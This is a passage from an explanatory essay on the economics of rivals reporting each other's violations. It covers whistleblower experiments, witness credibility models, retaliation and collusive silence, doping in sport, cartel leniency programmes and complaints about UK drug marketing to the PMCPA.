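| Less productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported misbehaviour | 64% | 89% |
| More productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
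| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |

Protection increased true reports, but it increased false ones by more. The likelihood ratio of a report fell from 3.3 to 1.2 for less productive employees, so their reports provide almost no evidence. For more productive employees, it fell from 4.6 to 2.3.

In the game, a prosecutor who cared only about money would break even on an investigation if the employer was two-thirds likely to be guilty. Reports were accurate at least that often without protection, but not once protection was introduced. Prosecutors who still investigated may have cared about the third player, since those who had shared more money in a separate game were more likely to act on a report. Employers had less to fear from reports with protection in place, and misbehaviour did not fall.

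People also appeared to learn. With protection for any report, less productive employees accused innocent employers 77% of the time in the first ten rounds and 90% in the last ten. Prosecutors investigated 73% of reports in the first ten and 57% in the last ten. A new reporting channel could therefore look better in its first year than it does later.

The false reports from productive employees are harder to explain, because these employees were in little danger of dismissal if they kept quiet. Of the 44 people who played this role opposite an honest employer, 16 never made a false report and 10 always did. Those 10 were more risk-averse, so they may have used reports as insurance.

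In another version, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the misbehaviour. This substantially reduced false reports and misbehaviour compared with protecting anyone who made a report, and employees were still more willing to report real misbehaviour than with no protection. So it matters a great deal whether the accuser's benefit depends on being right.

Buccirossi and colleagues criticise an earlier version of this research for assuming that whistleblowers could not be punished for fraudulent claims and that legal proceedings took no time. Real cases can last years, and an unprotected employee could lose their job in the meantime. A competitor doesn't depend on the accused for a salary, so the wait would usually be less of a hardship.

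### When several competitors accuse the same firm

Two accusations are much stronger evidence than one if they are independent. If Birch and a third firm, Cedar, each find their own sign that Alder skipped the test, the likelihood ratio is 12 × 12 = 144, and the inspector's belief rises from 10% to 94%. But if Cedar wrote only because it had heard about Birch's letter, its accusation adds nothing and the belief should stay at 57%. Rivals of a front-runner also share a motive for accusing it, so an inspector should find out what each accuser saw before treating the accusations as independent.

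Accusations can be unreliable even if the accusers never talk to one another. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a potential offender who has several opportunities to commit an offence, each observed by a different witness. Witnesses prefer to see the guilty convicted, but they also have private grudges or loyalties. If an accusation does not lead to a conviction, the accuser suffers retaliation or social stigma, which acts much like a penalty for a refuted report.

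A lone witness is more credible when accusers risk harm if their accusation fails. Suppose that grudges follow a standard normal distribution and that having seen an offence adds one standard deviation to the wish for a conviction. If accusers risk nothing, 84% of people who saw an offence will accuse, and so will 50% of those who saw nothing, a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. If the risk is enough to offset three standard deviations of that wish, the figures fall to 2.3% and 0.13%, and the ratio rises to about 17, so accusations are much rarer but each is stronger evidence. If the punishment for the offence is severe, offences also become rare.

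With two witnesses, the result depends on how the judge combines their reports. Suppose that the judge convicts when it is likely enough that the accused committed at least one offence, no matter which. Pei and Strulovici show that severe punishment then undermines the evidence:

- The judge convicts only when both witnesses accuse. If one accusation could lead to conviction, two would make it certain, and this would deter everyone. But if nobody offended, the judge would have no grounds to convict.
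- An offender who is safe from a single accusation commits at most one offence.
- A witness who saw an offence therefore expects the other witness to have seen nothing, and worries about being the only accuser. A witness who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other one did see something, and is bolder about making a false accusation.

As the punishment grows, the likelihood ratio of the reports falls towards 1, and the probability of an offence approaches the standard of proof. If the judge requires 90% certainty, nearly 90% of potential offenders commit an offence. Adding witnesses makes each one more likely to accuse but makes their reports less informative, even taken together.

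If the judge instead considers each offence separately, a witness no longer needs support from the others. Reports become highly informative again and severe punishment deters offences, but some verdicts look absurd. Suppose the standard of proof is 50% and a defendant is almost certainly guilty of one of two offences, with a 49.5% probability for each. The judge must acquit this person but convict someone who is 51% likely to have committed a single offence. A company would find it hard to keep to this rule when the public is demanding that it dismiss the first person.

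A milder punishment can also help. When the punishment is intermediate, one accusation may be enough to convict, and anyone who risks offending tends to commit both offences. Witnesses who have seen an offence therefore expect others to support them. Fewer people offend, but those who do commit more offences.

These results suggest a problem with the proposal by Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher that an inspector might test a winner only when two or more losers accuse. If each competitor knows about a different violation, this rule could discourage those with real evidence from accusing. It should be safer when all of them saw the same event, because someone who saw Alder skip a test would expect the others to have seen it too. The most extreme results require punishments that are very large relative to the gain from an offence.

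In Pei and Strulovici's model, punishing accusers after a wrongful conviction has the same effect as making witnesses care more about whether the accused is guilty. Reports still become uninformative if the judge pools the offences and the punishment for conviction is severe enough.

### Why the inspector should not always act on a report

The threat of retaliation can also silence a truthful accuser whose report would succeed. Suppose that Birch depends on Alder for a component, and Alder threatens to stop supplying it if an inspector ever visits. If the inspector visits only after receiving a letter, Alder will know from any visit that Birch wrote one. Birch therefore keeps quiet, the inspector never comes, and Alder never has to carry out the threat and lose a customer.

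In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that an authority that responds too strongly to reports stops people from making them, because its actions reveal who reported and so help the offender aim threats. The authority does better to intervene sometimes without a report and to ignore some of the reports it receives. If the inspector also visits one firm in five at random, Alder can no longer be sure that a visit means Birch reported. To carry out its threat, Alder would sometimes have to give up Birch's business even though Birch had stayed silent, which makes the threat expensive.

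Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried a related idea at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to VoxDev, they asked 2,245 workers about mistreatment by their direct supervisors. Some workers answered direct questions. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so anyone could deny having complained. The second method increased reports of physical harassment by 290% from a base of 1.5%, and of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%. Reports of threatening behaviour, which workers were already more willing to mention, increased by 45% from 9.9%.

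Added noise makes each complaint weaker evidence. Suppose rivals would report 60% of violators and 5% of clean firms, and the inspector's system also records a complaint against 10% of the firms that nobody reported. The system then holds complaints against 64% of violators and 14.5% of clean firms. The likelihood ratio falls from 12 to 4.4, and a complaint raises the inspector's belief that the firm is a violator to 33% instead of 57%. The noise is worthwhile if intimidation would otherwise have stopped nearly all reports, but wasteful if accusers have no retaliation to fear.

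Deniability also protects false accusers. The inspector can't fairly fine Birch for a refuted complaint that the system may have generated, and a fine would tell Alder that Birch had complained. Pei and Strulovici make a similar point about keeping reports secret unless two witnesses accuse. A lone accuser is then safe from retaliation but can also lie with impunity, so the problem shifts from witnesses staying silent to witnesses accusing falsely. An inspector therefore has to judge whether intimidation or false accusation is the greater risk. Rivals of similar size that don't trade with each other have many reasons to accuse falsely and few ways to intimidate each other, so penalties for false accusations should usually suit them better than deniability. A small firm that depends on the one it accuses may need deniability.

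### Testing the accuser with planted cases

An inspector may want competitors to look for violations as well as report those they happen to notice. But if almost everyone follows the rules, a firm can save money by reporting that its rival is clean without looking, and it will nearly always be right.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that motivates a monitor to check for violations even when checking takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor sees. The organiser secretly arranges for the person being monitored to break the rule occasionally, and pays the monitor for catching these planted violations. The person follows the rule almost, but not quite, all the time, which Rahman calls "virtual enforcement".

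Suppose examining Alder's product costs Birch $2,000 and real violations have almost disappeared. If the inspector plants a violation in 5% of cases, a reward of more than $40,000 for finding one makes the examination worthwhile. A penalty for false accusations stops Birch from claiming the reward without looking. The inspector knows which products have planted violations and can also include products it knows to be sound, so it can measure how often Birch reports a violation when there is one and when there isn't. These are the two percentages in the likelihood ratio, and they are otherwise hard to measure.

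The inspector would need Alder's cooperation, and Alder could tell Birch which cases were planted. Where a real violation would be dangerous, the inspector would have to use something harmless, such as a fake test record. A planted case may also not show how Birch behaves when a large contract is at stake. If Birch suspects a test, it can answer honestly and save its false accusations for real cases.

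### Do penalties silence honest accusers?

Penalties for refuted reports can also deter people who are telling the truth, especially if checks miss violations. If a check detects only half of them, an accuser who faces an $80,000 penalty has to be 67% sure of a violation before reporting it, instead of 33%. If it detects fewer than a third, even a competitor who is certain of the violation will stay silent. The doped losers in the earlier scheme had the same problem with unreliable tests.

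Lawmakers have often avoided such penalties for this reason. Mechtenberg and colleagues describe whistleblower laws that require only a reasonable belief in wrongdoing, since requiring proof would discourage people from coming forward. Sanctions for unsubstantiated claims are generally mild or absent, and protection often continues even if no misconduct occurred. Under these rules, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, although a dismissed claim isn't necessarily false.

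One reply is that a moderate penalty mainly stops reports based on weak suspicions, and an inspector can choose how strong a suspicion must be to justify a report. If a check costs $10,000 and a catch is worth $100,000, as before, the inspector should welcome any report from a rival who is at least 10% sure. With perfect checks and an investigation worth $20,000 to the accuser, a penalty of about $33,000 sets the threshold at 10%. If an investigation also costs an innocent firm $20,000 and the inspector takes this into account, the threshold should be 25% and the penalty $60,000. A much larger penalty would deter reports that the inspector wants to receive.

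Another reply is to hold a separate trial for false accusations. Buccirossi and colleagues point out that an acquittal need not lead to punishment for the accuser, because someone must still prove that the accuser fabricated the evidence. Suppose the first court acquits 20% of guilty firms and 90% of innocent ones, and the second convicts 10% of honest accusers and 80% of liars. An honest accuser then has a 2% chance of punishment, while a liar has a 72% chance. A $400,000 sanction would cost the honest accuser $8,000 on average and the liar $288,000.

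This works well when the accuser knows the truth, as the employee does in the model, but less well for competitors, who often have to guess. A firm that accuses its rival on a hunch hasn't fabricated anything, so the second court would acquit it. An inspector could combine a small penalty for every refuted report with a severe one for proven fabrication, so that guessing is unprofitable but an honest mistake isn't ruinous.

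A reward can also compensate honest accusers for the risks they take, including retaliation. In the single-trial version of the model, a reward equal to the sanction plus twice the damage from retaliation is enough to produce true accusations without false ones. The inspector can also keep investigations confidential and let the accused firm continue its bid in the meantime, to reduce what a false accuser gains. If an investigation was worth $20,000 to the accuser and these measures make it worth nothing, a $50,000 penalty deters weak accusations as effectively as an $80,000 penalty did before.

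## When competitors keep silent about each other

A competitor may have good evidence against a rival, face only a moderate penalty for being wrong, and still say nothing. It may expect the rival to retaliate, perhaps with evidence of its own. It may fear that a scandal will drive customers away from the whole industry, or its staff may think that telling on a colleague is worse than cheating. An inspector who receives no reports can't tell which of these reasons applies, but they call for different remedies. Leniency, for example, can help an informant who has something to confess, but it doesn't address the fear of losing friends.

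### The cost of retaliation

Without retaliation, Birch accused Alder if it thought the probability of a violation, *q*, was above one third. In units of $10,000, the investigation itself was worth *H* = 2 to Birch, a confirmed violation added *G* = 10, and a refuted report carried a penalty of *F* = 8.

Suppose now that Alder responds to any report, true or false, in a way that costs Birch an amount *C*. Alder might cancel an order, for instance, or poach Birch's engineers. A report is then worth

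*H* + *qG* − (1 − *q*)*F* − *C*

so Birch reports when

*q* > (*F* + *C* − *H*)/(*G* + *F*)

| Cost of retaliation | How sure Birch must be, with an $80,000 penalty | How sure Birch must be, with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | Always accuses |
| $30,000 | 50% | 10% |
| $60,000 | 67% | 40% |
| $90,000 | 83% | 70% |
| $120,000 | Never accuses | Never accuses |

Reports stop altogether when *C* reaches *G* + *H*, because retaliation then costs as much as Birch could gain from a correct accusation. The penalty doesn't affect this limit, since an accuser who is certain of being right doesn't expect to pay it. An inspector can therefore make up for moderate retaliation by cutting the penalty, but severe retaliation requires another remedy, such as a reward for confirmed reports. That reward might have to be large. With retaliation at $60,000 and the penalty at $80,000, a reward of $180,000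 is needed to bring the threshold back down to one third.

Retaliation can silence a competitor well before this limit. When Birch found a sign that Alder had skipped the safety test, such as a missing booking at the testing laboratory, it was 57% sure of a violation. A retaliation cost of about $43,000 is enough to stop Birch from reporting on that evidence.

Alder's best deterrent may be the threat to report Birch in return. If Birch has also skipped a test, a confirmed accusation would cost it the $500,000 fine. Even a 24% chance of that fine costs Birch $120,000 on average, so it will keep quiet however sure it is about Alder. A firm that has followed the rules has less to fear from a counter-accusation. Where this kind of retaliation is the main obstacle to reporting, reports should therefore come mostly from honest firms, whereas in the doping scheme they came only from cheats.

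Alder could also pay Birch to keep quiet, much as some companies pay rivals to withdraw protests over government contracts. A report is worth at most $120,000 to Birch and would cost Alder at least the $500,000 fine, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off than if Birch reported.

### Silence in a repeated contest

Competitors who meet regularly can keep each other's secrets without threats or payments. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, compete every year, and each says nothing about the other until one of them reports. From then on, both report everything they find. The firm that reports first makes a one-off gain *g*, but it loses *l* in every later year because of the reports and investigations that follow.

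To compare the two, economists use a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar that a firm expects next year. It is below 1 because firms prefer money sooner and may not be competing next year. The later losses add up to δ*l* + δ²*l* + δ³*l* and so on, so silence is stable if

*g* ≤ *l* × δ/(1 − δ)

If the gain is 5 and the yearly loss is 1, δ must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. With an interest rate of 5% and a 90% chance that the firms will compete again next year, δ is 0.86 and both stay silent. If the chance falls to 85%, δ is 0.81 and each would rather report. An unusually large contract has the same effect, because a gain of 10 requires a δ of at least 0.91. An inspector may therefore learn most from firms that are about to leave the market or are competing for a far more valuable contract than usual.

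This silence also requires each firm to find out when a rival has reported it. That is easy with two firms. In a larger industry, firms have more trouble knowing whom to punish if the inspector keeps reports confidential, although they could respond by all punishing each other.

Even when the condition for lasting silence holds, silence may not occur, because reporting is also stable if each firm expects the other to report. *l* also need not be a loss. In the doping scheme of Berentsen and colleagues, for example, both athletes can be better off when losers report. Silence is more likely where investigations harm the competitors more than a cleaner contest benefits them.

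### When a scandal hurts everyone

Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) argue in *Nobody’s Innocent* that customers who abandon a sport after a doping scandal discourage its organisers from stamping out doping. Their model adds customers to the usual game between an athlete and an organiser who decides whether to test.

In their example, catching a doped athlete is worth 8 to the organiser if customers stay, while leaving the athlete untested is worth 5. The organiser therefore wants to test if doping is common enough, and athletes dope 25% of the time. But if customers leave after a scandal, catching a doped athlete is worth only 4, so the organiser does better not to test and every athlete dopes.

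Doping is less common when customers estimate how widespread it is and may leave even without a scandal. But athletes still dope about 59% of the time, more than twice the rate when customers don't care about doping.

These percentages come from invented payoffs, but the main result requires only that a scandal hurts the organiser more than undetected doping does. Professional cycling suggests that this harm can be large. A German public television channel stopped its live broadcast of the 2007 Tour de France after a German rider failed a test. It came back the next year, but its market share fell from 13% in 2008 to about 9% in 2009, and it stopped covering the race in 2012. The team sponsors Phonak and Gerolsteiner also left after their riders' doping cases.

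A competitor who knows about a violation faces a similar problem. Suppose that a confirmed violation by Alder would cost Birch $60,000 because customers lose confidence in the whole industry. Birch's further gain from being right falls from $100,000 to $40,000, and it must be 50% sure before it reports, instead of 33%. Retaliation can follow any report, but Birch loses this $60,000 only if the accusation is correct, so the loss discourages true reports and leaves false ones as attractive as before. If there were no penalty for refuted reports and a scandal would cost Birch more than $100,000, Birch would gain more by accusing Alder when Alder was innocent than when it was guilty.

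Buechel and colleagues propose telling customers about tests as well as scandals, so that customers can stay when athletes pass serious tests and leave when nobody tests. In the example, a one-in-four chance that customers leave an untested sport is enough to make testing worthwhile. But fans who enjoy a sport may not leave, and universal doping with no tests remains possible unless customers really do insist on proof that the sport is clean. Another solution is to leave enforcement to police and courts, which don't lose money when viewers switch off, although this fails if they can't investigate without the sport's cooperation.

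The same problem can arise in the clothing and food industries, where a company that finds child labour or poor hygiene at a supplier damages its own reputation by exposing what it found.

### Codes of silence in sport

The economic models assume that competitors report whenever it pays. Interviews with athletes suggest that many would hesitate even if it did.

Kelsey Erickson and co-authors spoke to 28 student track and field athletes for *I don’t know if I would report them*. Half were from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. They agreed that doping was wrong and said they wouldn't do it themselves, but whether they would report somebody else depended on the situation, according to Global Sport Matters' *Study shows student-athletes hesitant to report PED abuse* (2019). Erickson attributed this to the athlete's relationship with the other person. The students were more willing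 to confront a doper than to report one, which may stop the doping but leaves the inspector uninformed.

For *Qualitative analysis of the factors associated with whistleblowing intentions among athletes* (2024), Toner, Jones and colleagues asked 33 athletes from six European countries to imagine overhearing a teammate admit to using steroids and tell two others where to get them. Many felt they had a duty to report it. Others wanted to deal with it inside the club or worried about how reporting would hurt them. Toner and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between fairness, which means treating everyone equally, and loyalty to one's own group.

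In another study by Erickson's team, three athletes who had reported doping felt the same conflict, and all of them delayed reporting because they felt guilty about betraying teammates.

The fear of retaliation has a real basis. The runner Yuliya Stepanova and her husband Vitaliy Stepanov exposed systematic doping in Russia in 2014 and fled the country. In 2016, hackers broke into the account in which Stepanova had to record her whereabouts for drug testers. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) found that the hackers had accessed no other athlete's account in this way.

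Some athletes face more ordinary obstacles to reporting doping. Erickson, Backhouse and Patterson (2019), in *Blowing the whistle on doping in sport through evidence-informed policy making*, surveyed and interviewed international athletes and coaches in the United States and the United Kingdom for WADA. Most considered it their responsibility to report doping and said they would, but most had not heard of WADA's whistleblower programme. They were unsure which organisations to trust and whether anyone acted on tips, and they worried about being wrong and about ending somebody's career. At the time, 26 of 35 international sports federations had a reporting platform, but only 24 of 141 national anti-doping organisations did.

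The interviews probably overstate how many of the 33 European athletes would report doping. None had ever reported anyone, and stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do, especially when they are talking to researchers about something most of them consider a duty. But the athletes were imagining a teammate who doped. They may feel much less loyalty to a rival who has just beaten them, so these findings could exaggerate how often direct competitors keep silent about each other.

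Professional cycling shows how much a whole sport can hide. In 1998, the Tour de France expelled the Festina team after a search of a team car turned up a large supply of drugs. Play the Game's *When the silence of sport was broken* credits the scandal with showing the public that elite athletes were doping on an industrial scale. Doping on that scale takes many people, yet the search of the car exposed it rather than a report from a rival team.

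### Using loyalty against cheating

In *Sport as a Common Property Resource*, Bird and Wagner (1997) hoped to make better use of athletes' opinions of each other. They compared doping to the overuse of a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, because when all athletes dope, they damage their health and hardly change their chances of winning.

Bird and Wagner thought testing by a central authority was ineffective and would become less effective as drugs became harder to detect. They proposed a diary of each athlete's drug use and a system of "collegial enforcement", in which athletes would help police each other. They meant both to encourage athletes to disapprove of unfair drug use, because they saw such disapproval as the only real hope of controlling it. Their main evidence was golf, where players obey many rules even when nobody could catch them breaking one.

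Golf may make self-policing look easier than it is in other sports, since a golfer who moves a ball an inch gains less than a cyclist who takes an effective drug. But Fink and Smith (2012), in *Norms in Sports Contests*, found evidence that Tour de France riders also enforce unofficial rules among themselves, which they can do when they can easily watch and punish each other.

Cycling also had a serious doping problem, which suggests that peer pressure can support either honesty or silence. Riders who can easily punish a colleague for bad manners can also punish one who talks to the authorities. An inspector who relies on competitors to police each other therefore needs to know whether they would punish misconduct or the reporting of it.

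A norm against cheating could also make athletes less likely to leave the reporting to somebody else. Athletes have less to lose by reporting a doper if the other athletes admire them for it instead of shunning them.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Companies that fix prices together have an even better reason to stay silent, because a firm that reports the cartel also incriminates itself. Leniency programmes encourage reporting by reducing or cancelling the punishment of a violator who comes forward. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, describes how the United States made its programme more effective. The first version for cartels, in 1978, left so much to officials' discretion that very few firms applied. In 1993, the government made full immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that was not yet under investigation, and the number of applications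 increased more than tenfold.

Suppose Alder and Birch have been rigging their bids for city contracts. Each expects to make another $200,000 by continuing. If neither confesses, there is still a 10% chance that the inspector finds out and fines each firm $500,000, so silence is worth $150,000 to each. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would have to pay the fine, so neither confesses.

When the first to confess gets full immunity, staying silent depends on trusting the other to do the same. If Alder confesses and Birch doesn't, Birch pays $500,000. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and loses $250,000 on average. Birch therefore does better to confess if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that Alder will. If the inspector's own chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, that threshold falls to 17%.

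In *Leniency Programs*, Harrington (2016) uses "prosecution effect" for a cartel member's fear of getting caught anyway and "pre-emption effect" for its fear that another member will confess first. A more effective inspector increases both, because each firm becomes more nervous about getting caught and knows that its partner has too.

Immunity for everyone who confesses would weaken this pressure, because a firm could wait until its partner had confessed and then do the same. In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo therefore favours a "winner take all" rule, under which the first firm to report also receives the fines that the others pay. If fines are high enough, this rule prevents cartels from forming at no cost to the authority. In the example, a reward of more than $150,000 would make Birch confess even if it trusted Alder completely, and Alder's fine would more than cover the reward.

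Rewards for employees who report a cartel could add to the pressure on it. Spagnolo cites a model by Aubert, Kovacic and Rey in which a firm has to buy the silence of every employee who knows about the cartel, so the cartel becomes more expensive to run as more people could claim a reward.

It is hard to tell how well leniency works in practice, because a rise in convictions could mean that authorities are catching more cartels or that there are more to catch. A programme that deterred every cartel would receive no applications. Spagnolo believes that leniency is effective but admits that nobody knows. Brenner's early study of the European Union's 1996 programme found that it helped investigators obtain information, but not enough to increase deterrence.

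### How leniency can help a cartel

Leniency also makes violations cheaper. Motta and Polo, in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, point out that firms may be more willing to collude if they expect a reduced fine. Suppose investigators convict 40% of the cartels they investigate, and the fine is $500,000. A firm under investigation then expects to lose $200,000. If the authority cuts the fine to $150,000 for firms that cooperate, they will all confess. The conviction rate rises to 100%, but each firm under investigation loses $50,000 less than it would have expected to lose without leniency. Motta and Polo nevertheless find that reduced fines can improve enforcement in some circumstances, because an authority with a small budget can spend less of it on proving cases and more on looking for cartels.

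Leniency can also help criminals keep their promises to each other. Suppose that a company bribes an official, who takes the money and does nothing in return. Without leniency, the company can't credibly threaten to report the official, since it would also have to admit to the bribe. Leniency makes the threat credible if it reduces the company's own punishment enough. Each side can then use its evidence to hold the other to the deal, so a corrupt deal that neither would have trusted becomes possible. Buccirossi and Spagnolo found that a reward for reporting destroys this arrangement, because neither side can then believe the other's promise to keep quiet.

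Bid-rigging firms can use the same threat to stop one another from undercutting the agreed price. Procurement rules may strengthen the threat. In the European Union and the United States, an authority that discovers rigged bids must cancel the auction and rerun it. A firm that undercuts its partners and then reports them to escape the fine therefore loses the contract it has just won.

Spagnolo also describes a model by Ellis and Wilson in which a firm uses leniency to damage its competitors. When it reports the cartel, the other firms are fined and their managers go to prison, while it keeps its own money and staff for the competition that follows. Firms that foresee this have another reason not to form a cartel. But if they do form one, leniency makes it more stable, because any firm that breaks the agreement can expect the others to report the cartel. In the model, the cartels that survive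 are the most harmful ones.

In this model, a selfish motive does not make a report unreliable, because a firm that reports a cartel to hurt its rivals has to provide evidence of a crime it took part in. The motive does affect when the firm reports, so the inspector may have to wait until the firm would rather compete than collude.

### Leniency in the laboratory

Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten tested some of these ideas in an experiment with four sets of rules. Under one, participants playing rival firms could not communicate, and there was no law against cartels. Under the others, they could form a cartel, and a report led to a fine of 10% of revenue. Of these three, one offered no leniency, another reduced the fine for firms that reported, and the last paid those firms part of the other firms' fines.

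Participants used the threat of a report to hold cartels together, but more so without leniency than with it. Rewards did not increase deterrence. Both findings seem to contradict the theory, but Spagnolo thinks the design may explain them. Whoever charged the lowest price won all the customers, so a firm undercut by its partners had no revenue and paid no fine, and could report them at no cost even without leniency. Participants also made their decisions only once, so they had no chance to learn how the rules worked.

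Hinloopen and Soetevent corrected both problems. Their participants played repeatedly, and reporting had a small cost. The first firm to report escaped its fine, the second paid half, and any others paid in full. With leniency, participants formed fewer cartels, and those cartels broke up sooner. But after a conviction, they went back to colluding as often as they did without leniency. The fines did not increase for repeat offenders, so a convicted cartel had as much to gain from starting again as it had the first time.

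Hamaguchi and Kawagoe forced all their participants into cartels to see who would report them. Larger cartels were more likely to break up, as the theory predicts. But participants reported about as readily when everyone who confessed could receive leniency as when only the first could, which is evidence that a race to report first matters little. Since nobody could refuse to collude, the experiment doesn't show whether such a race would stop cartels from forming.

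### Joint and separate offences

Leniency suits cartels because the members can't avoid collecting evidence against each other. They have to agree on prices, check that everyone is charging them and settle disputes. Spagnolo contrasts this with someone who commits a crime alone and takes care not to be seen. When Alder and Birch each skip a safety test in secret, neither needs the other's help, and each may have no proof of what the other did.

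Leniency also helps the informant less when the offences are separate. A firm that reports its own cartel needs immunity because its evidence incriminates both firms. Birch can report Alder's missing test without mentioning its own, so the fine for its own violation deters it from reporting only if the report might lead the inspector to look at Birch too. If Birch followed the rules, it doesn't need leniency. The doping scheme is an unusual case in which the informant needs immunity even though the offences are separate, because an athlete's own doping proves that the winner doped.

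The World Anti-Doping Code offers this kind of leniency by allowing a reduced punishment for athletes whose information exposes someone else's violation. This may persuade doped athletes to talk, but it gives clean athletes no incentive to report what they know.

Separate offences start to resemble a cartel when each firm can prove what the other did and both keep quiet. An inspector can break this joint silence as if it were a cartel, by offering immunity to the first firm that reports both violations. If Birch mainly feared that Alder would retaliate by exposing Birch's own missing test, immunity removes most of that threat. But Alder can still cancel orders, and Birch's reputation can still suffer. Motchenkova and van der Laan, whose model Spagnolo describes, found that a large firm active in many markets may refuse leniency to protect its reputation, since a conviction in one market can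 drive away customers in the others.

Giving a firm immunity for its own offence when it reports a rival's separate offence can also encourage violations. Random checks deter Birch from skipping the test only because it could be fined. If Birch has proof against Alder and can exchange it for immunity when the inspector arrives, it can skip the test without risking the fine. Immunity should therefore cover only firms that report before a check begins, and they should still have to run the tests they skipped.

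## Industries in which competitors already report each other

British drug companies have complained to a self-regulator about each other's marketing for decades, and American companies that lose bids for government contracts often challenge the award. Both systems publish figures, which give some idea of how rivals behave when the accuser is a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect. Neither system was designed to test the theory, and the figures cannot show how often rivals notice a problem but don't report it.

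### Complaints about drug marketing

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry has a code of practice for promoting prescription medicines. Among other things, the code bans misleading claims and advertising a drug for a disease it isn't licensed to treat. In 1993, the association set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to handle complaints.

Anyone can complain to the PMCPA, including doctors, patients and employees. However, a company complaining about another company must first tell its rival that it intends to complain and offer to discuss the matter at a senior level, according to the PMCPA's *Abridged Complaints Procedure Q and As*. The PMCPA accepts the complaint only if the rival refuses or the talks fail.

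A panel of PMCPA staff then decides the case on the evidence both sides submit. The panel doesn't investigate, so the accuser has to show that a breach is more likely than not. Either side can appeal to a board made up mostly of people from outside the industry. A company that has broken the code must promise to stop, and the PMCPA publishes a report of the case. More serious cases can lead to an audit, a public reprimand or suspension from the trade association. The association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years in 2023 over a course linked to its weight-loss drug Saxenda, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Delayed rulings on drug company marketing code breaches ‘untenable’ for patient health*.

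When one company accuses another, the company that loses pays a charge. The PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025* gives this as £5,000 for each "matter" (a separate allegation), or £6,000 for companies outside the association. An unsuccessful appeal raises it to £13,000 or £14,000. Complainants from outside the industry pay nothing. Cases received in 2024 contained nearly six matters on average, so a member company that lost on every point of a typical case would owe about £29,000. Because each matter is charged separately, companies have a reason not to pad a strong complaint with weak allegations.

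These are small sums for the industry. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, estimated that the charges and related costs came to about 0.005% of UK prescription drug revenue. A penalty this small should discourage only complaints based on faint suspicions, but companies also have little reason to make groundless complaints, because they gain little unless they win. The accused company can normally keep using an advertisement until the panel rules, and the PMCPA did not order a suspension in any of the cases it received from 2022 to 2024.

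### Why rivals complain less than they used to

Companies made about a quarter of the complaints in the years that Zetterqvist and colleagues studied, but that share has since fallen sharply. The table combines their count with figures from the PMCPA's *2017 Annual Report*, its *Annual Report 2021* and its 2025 report. The figures from 2023 on include only complaints that the PMCPA took forward.

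| Year of complaint | Complaints from rival companies | All complaints | Rivals' share | Average weeks to complete a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2012 | 243 | 933 | 26% | 11.8 (in 2004) |
| 2015 | 12 | 54 | 22% | 9.8 |
| 2016 | 11 | 76 | 14% | 11.9 |
| 2017 | 4 | 72 | 6% | 15.2 |
| 2021 | 8 | 143 | 6% | 38.4 |
| 2023 | 2 | 130 | 2% | 60.4 |
| 2024 | 5 | 119 | 4% | 52.2 |
| 2025 | 9 | 100 | 9% | Not yet known |

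Delays can't fully explain the decline in complaints between rivals, because rivals had almost stopped complaining by 2017, when a case still took only about 15 weeks. The charge for a failed complaint has also risen since 2017, but only from £3,500 to £5,000.

Companies may have less to complain about. In Sweden, which has a similar system, the number of journal advertisements aimed at health professionals fell from 1,962 in 2004 to 598 in 2012. If British companies also moved their marketing out of journals, rivals would have seen less of it. Companies may also be settling more disputes in the talks required before a complaint. As Zetterqvist and colleagues point out, a company that stops a campaign after such talks avoids a ruling, and the public probably never hears about it.

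A less innocent possibility is collusive silence, in which companies avoid reporting each other's breaches. The largest drug companies have competed for decades, and many have broken the code repeatedly. Of the 159 companies that the PMCPA ruled against between 2004 and 2021, 20 faced sanctions in at least half of those years. A company with such a record has good reason not to report a rival that could report it in return. The figures are consistent with collusive silence, but private settlements would produce much the same figures.

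British advertising as a whole shows a similar reluctance. Cluley (2018), in *Complaining about rivals*, found that most firms rarely complained about competitors to the industry's self-regulator. A few complained much more often, and some of those used complaints to attack their rivals. An inspector could therefore receive few complaints from an industry and still be misled, if most came from the same aggressive firm.

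### The quality of rivals' complaints

The PMCPA's 2025 figures show how many complaints from each source passed its first checks, which remove complaints that fall outside the code or have too little evidence. The PMCPA doesn't publish the share of rivals' complaints that it upholds. The table leaves out four admissions by companies about themselves and 70 complaints that did not concern a drug company.

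| Source of complaint, 2025 | Complaints | Taken forward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Health professionals, identity confirmed | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Health professionals, identity not confirmed | 74 | 46 | 62% |
| Members of the public | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Current and former staff and contractors | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Others and unknown | 33 | 12 | 36% |

Rivals' complaints survive the first check most often, even though rivals have the most obvious motive for making trouble. This isn't surprising, since they know the code, can pay people to assemble evidence, have already heard the other side in the compulsory talks and will have to pay if they lose. But there were only ten complaints, so the 90% could easily have been 70% in another year, and surviving the first check means only that there is a case to answer.

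The low figure for staff is more worrying, because they are the most likely to know what a company is hiding. They may find it hard to document what they know, or their grievances may often have nothing to do with the code, but thirteen complaints are too few to tell.

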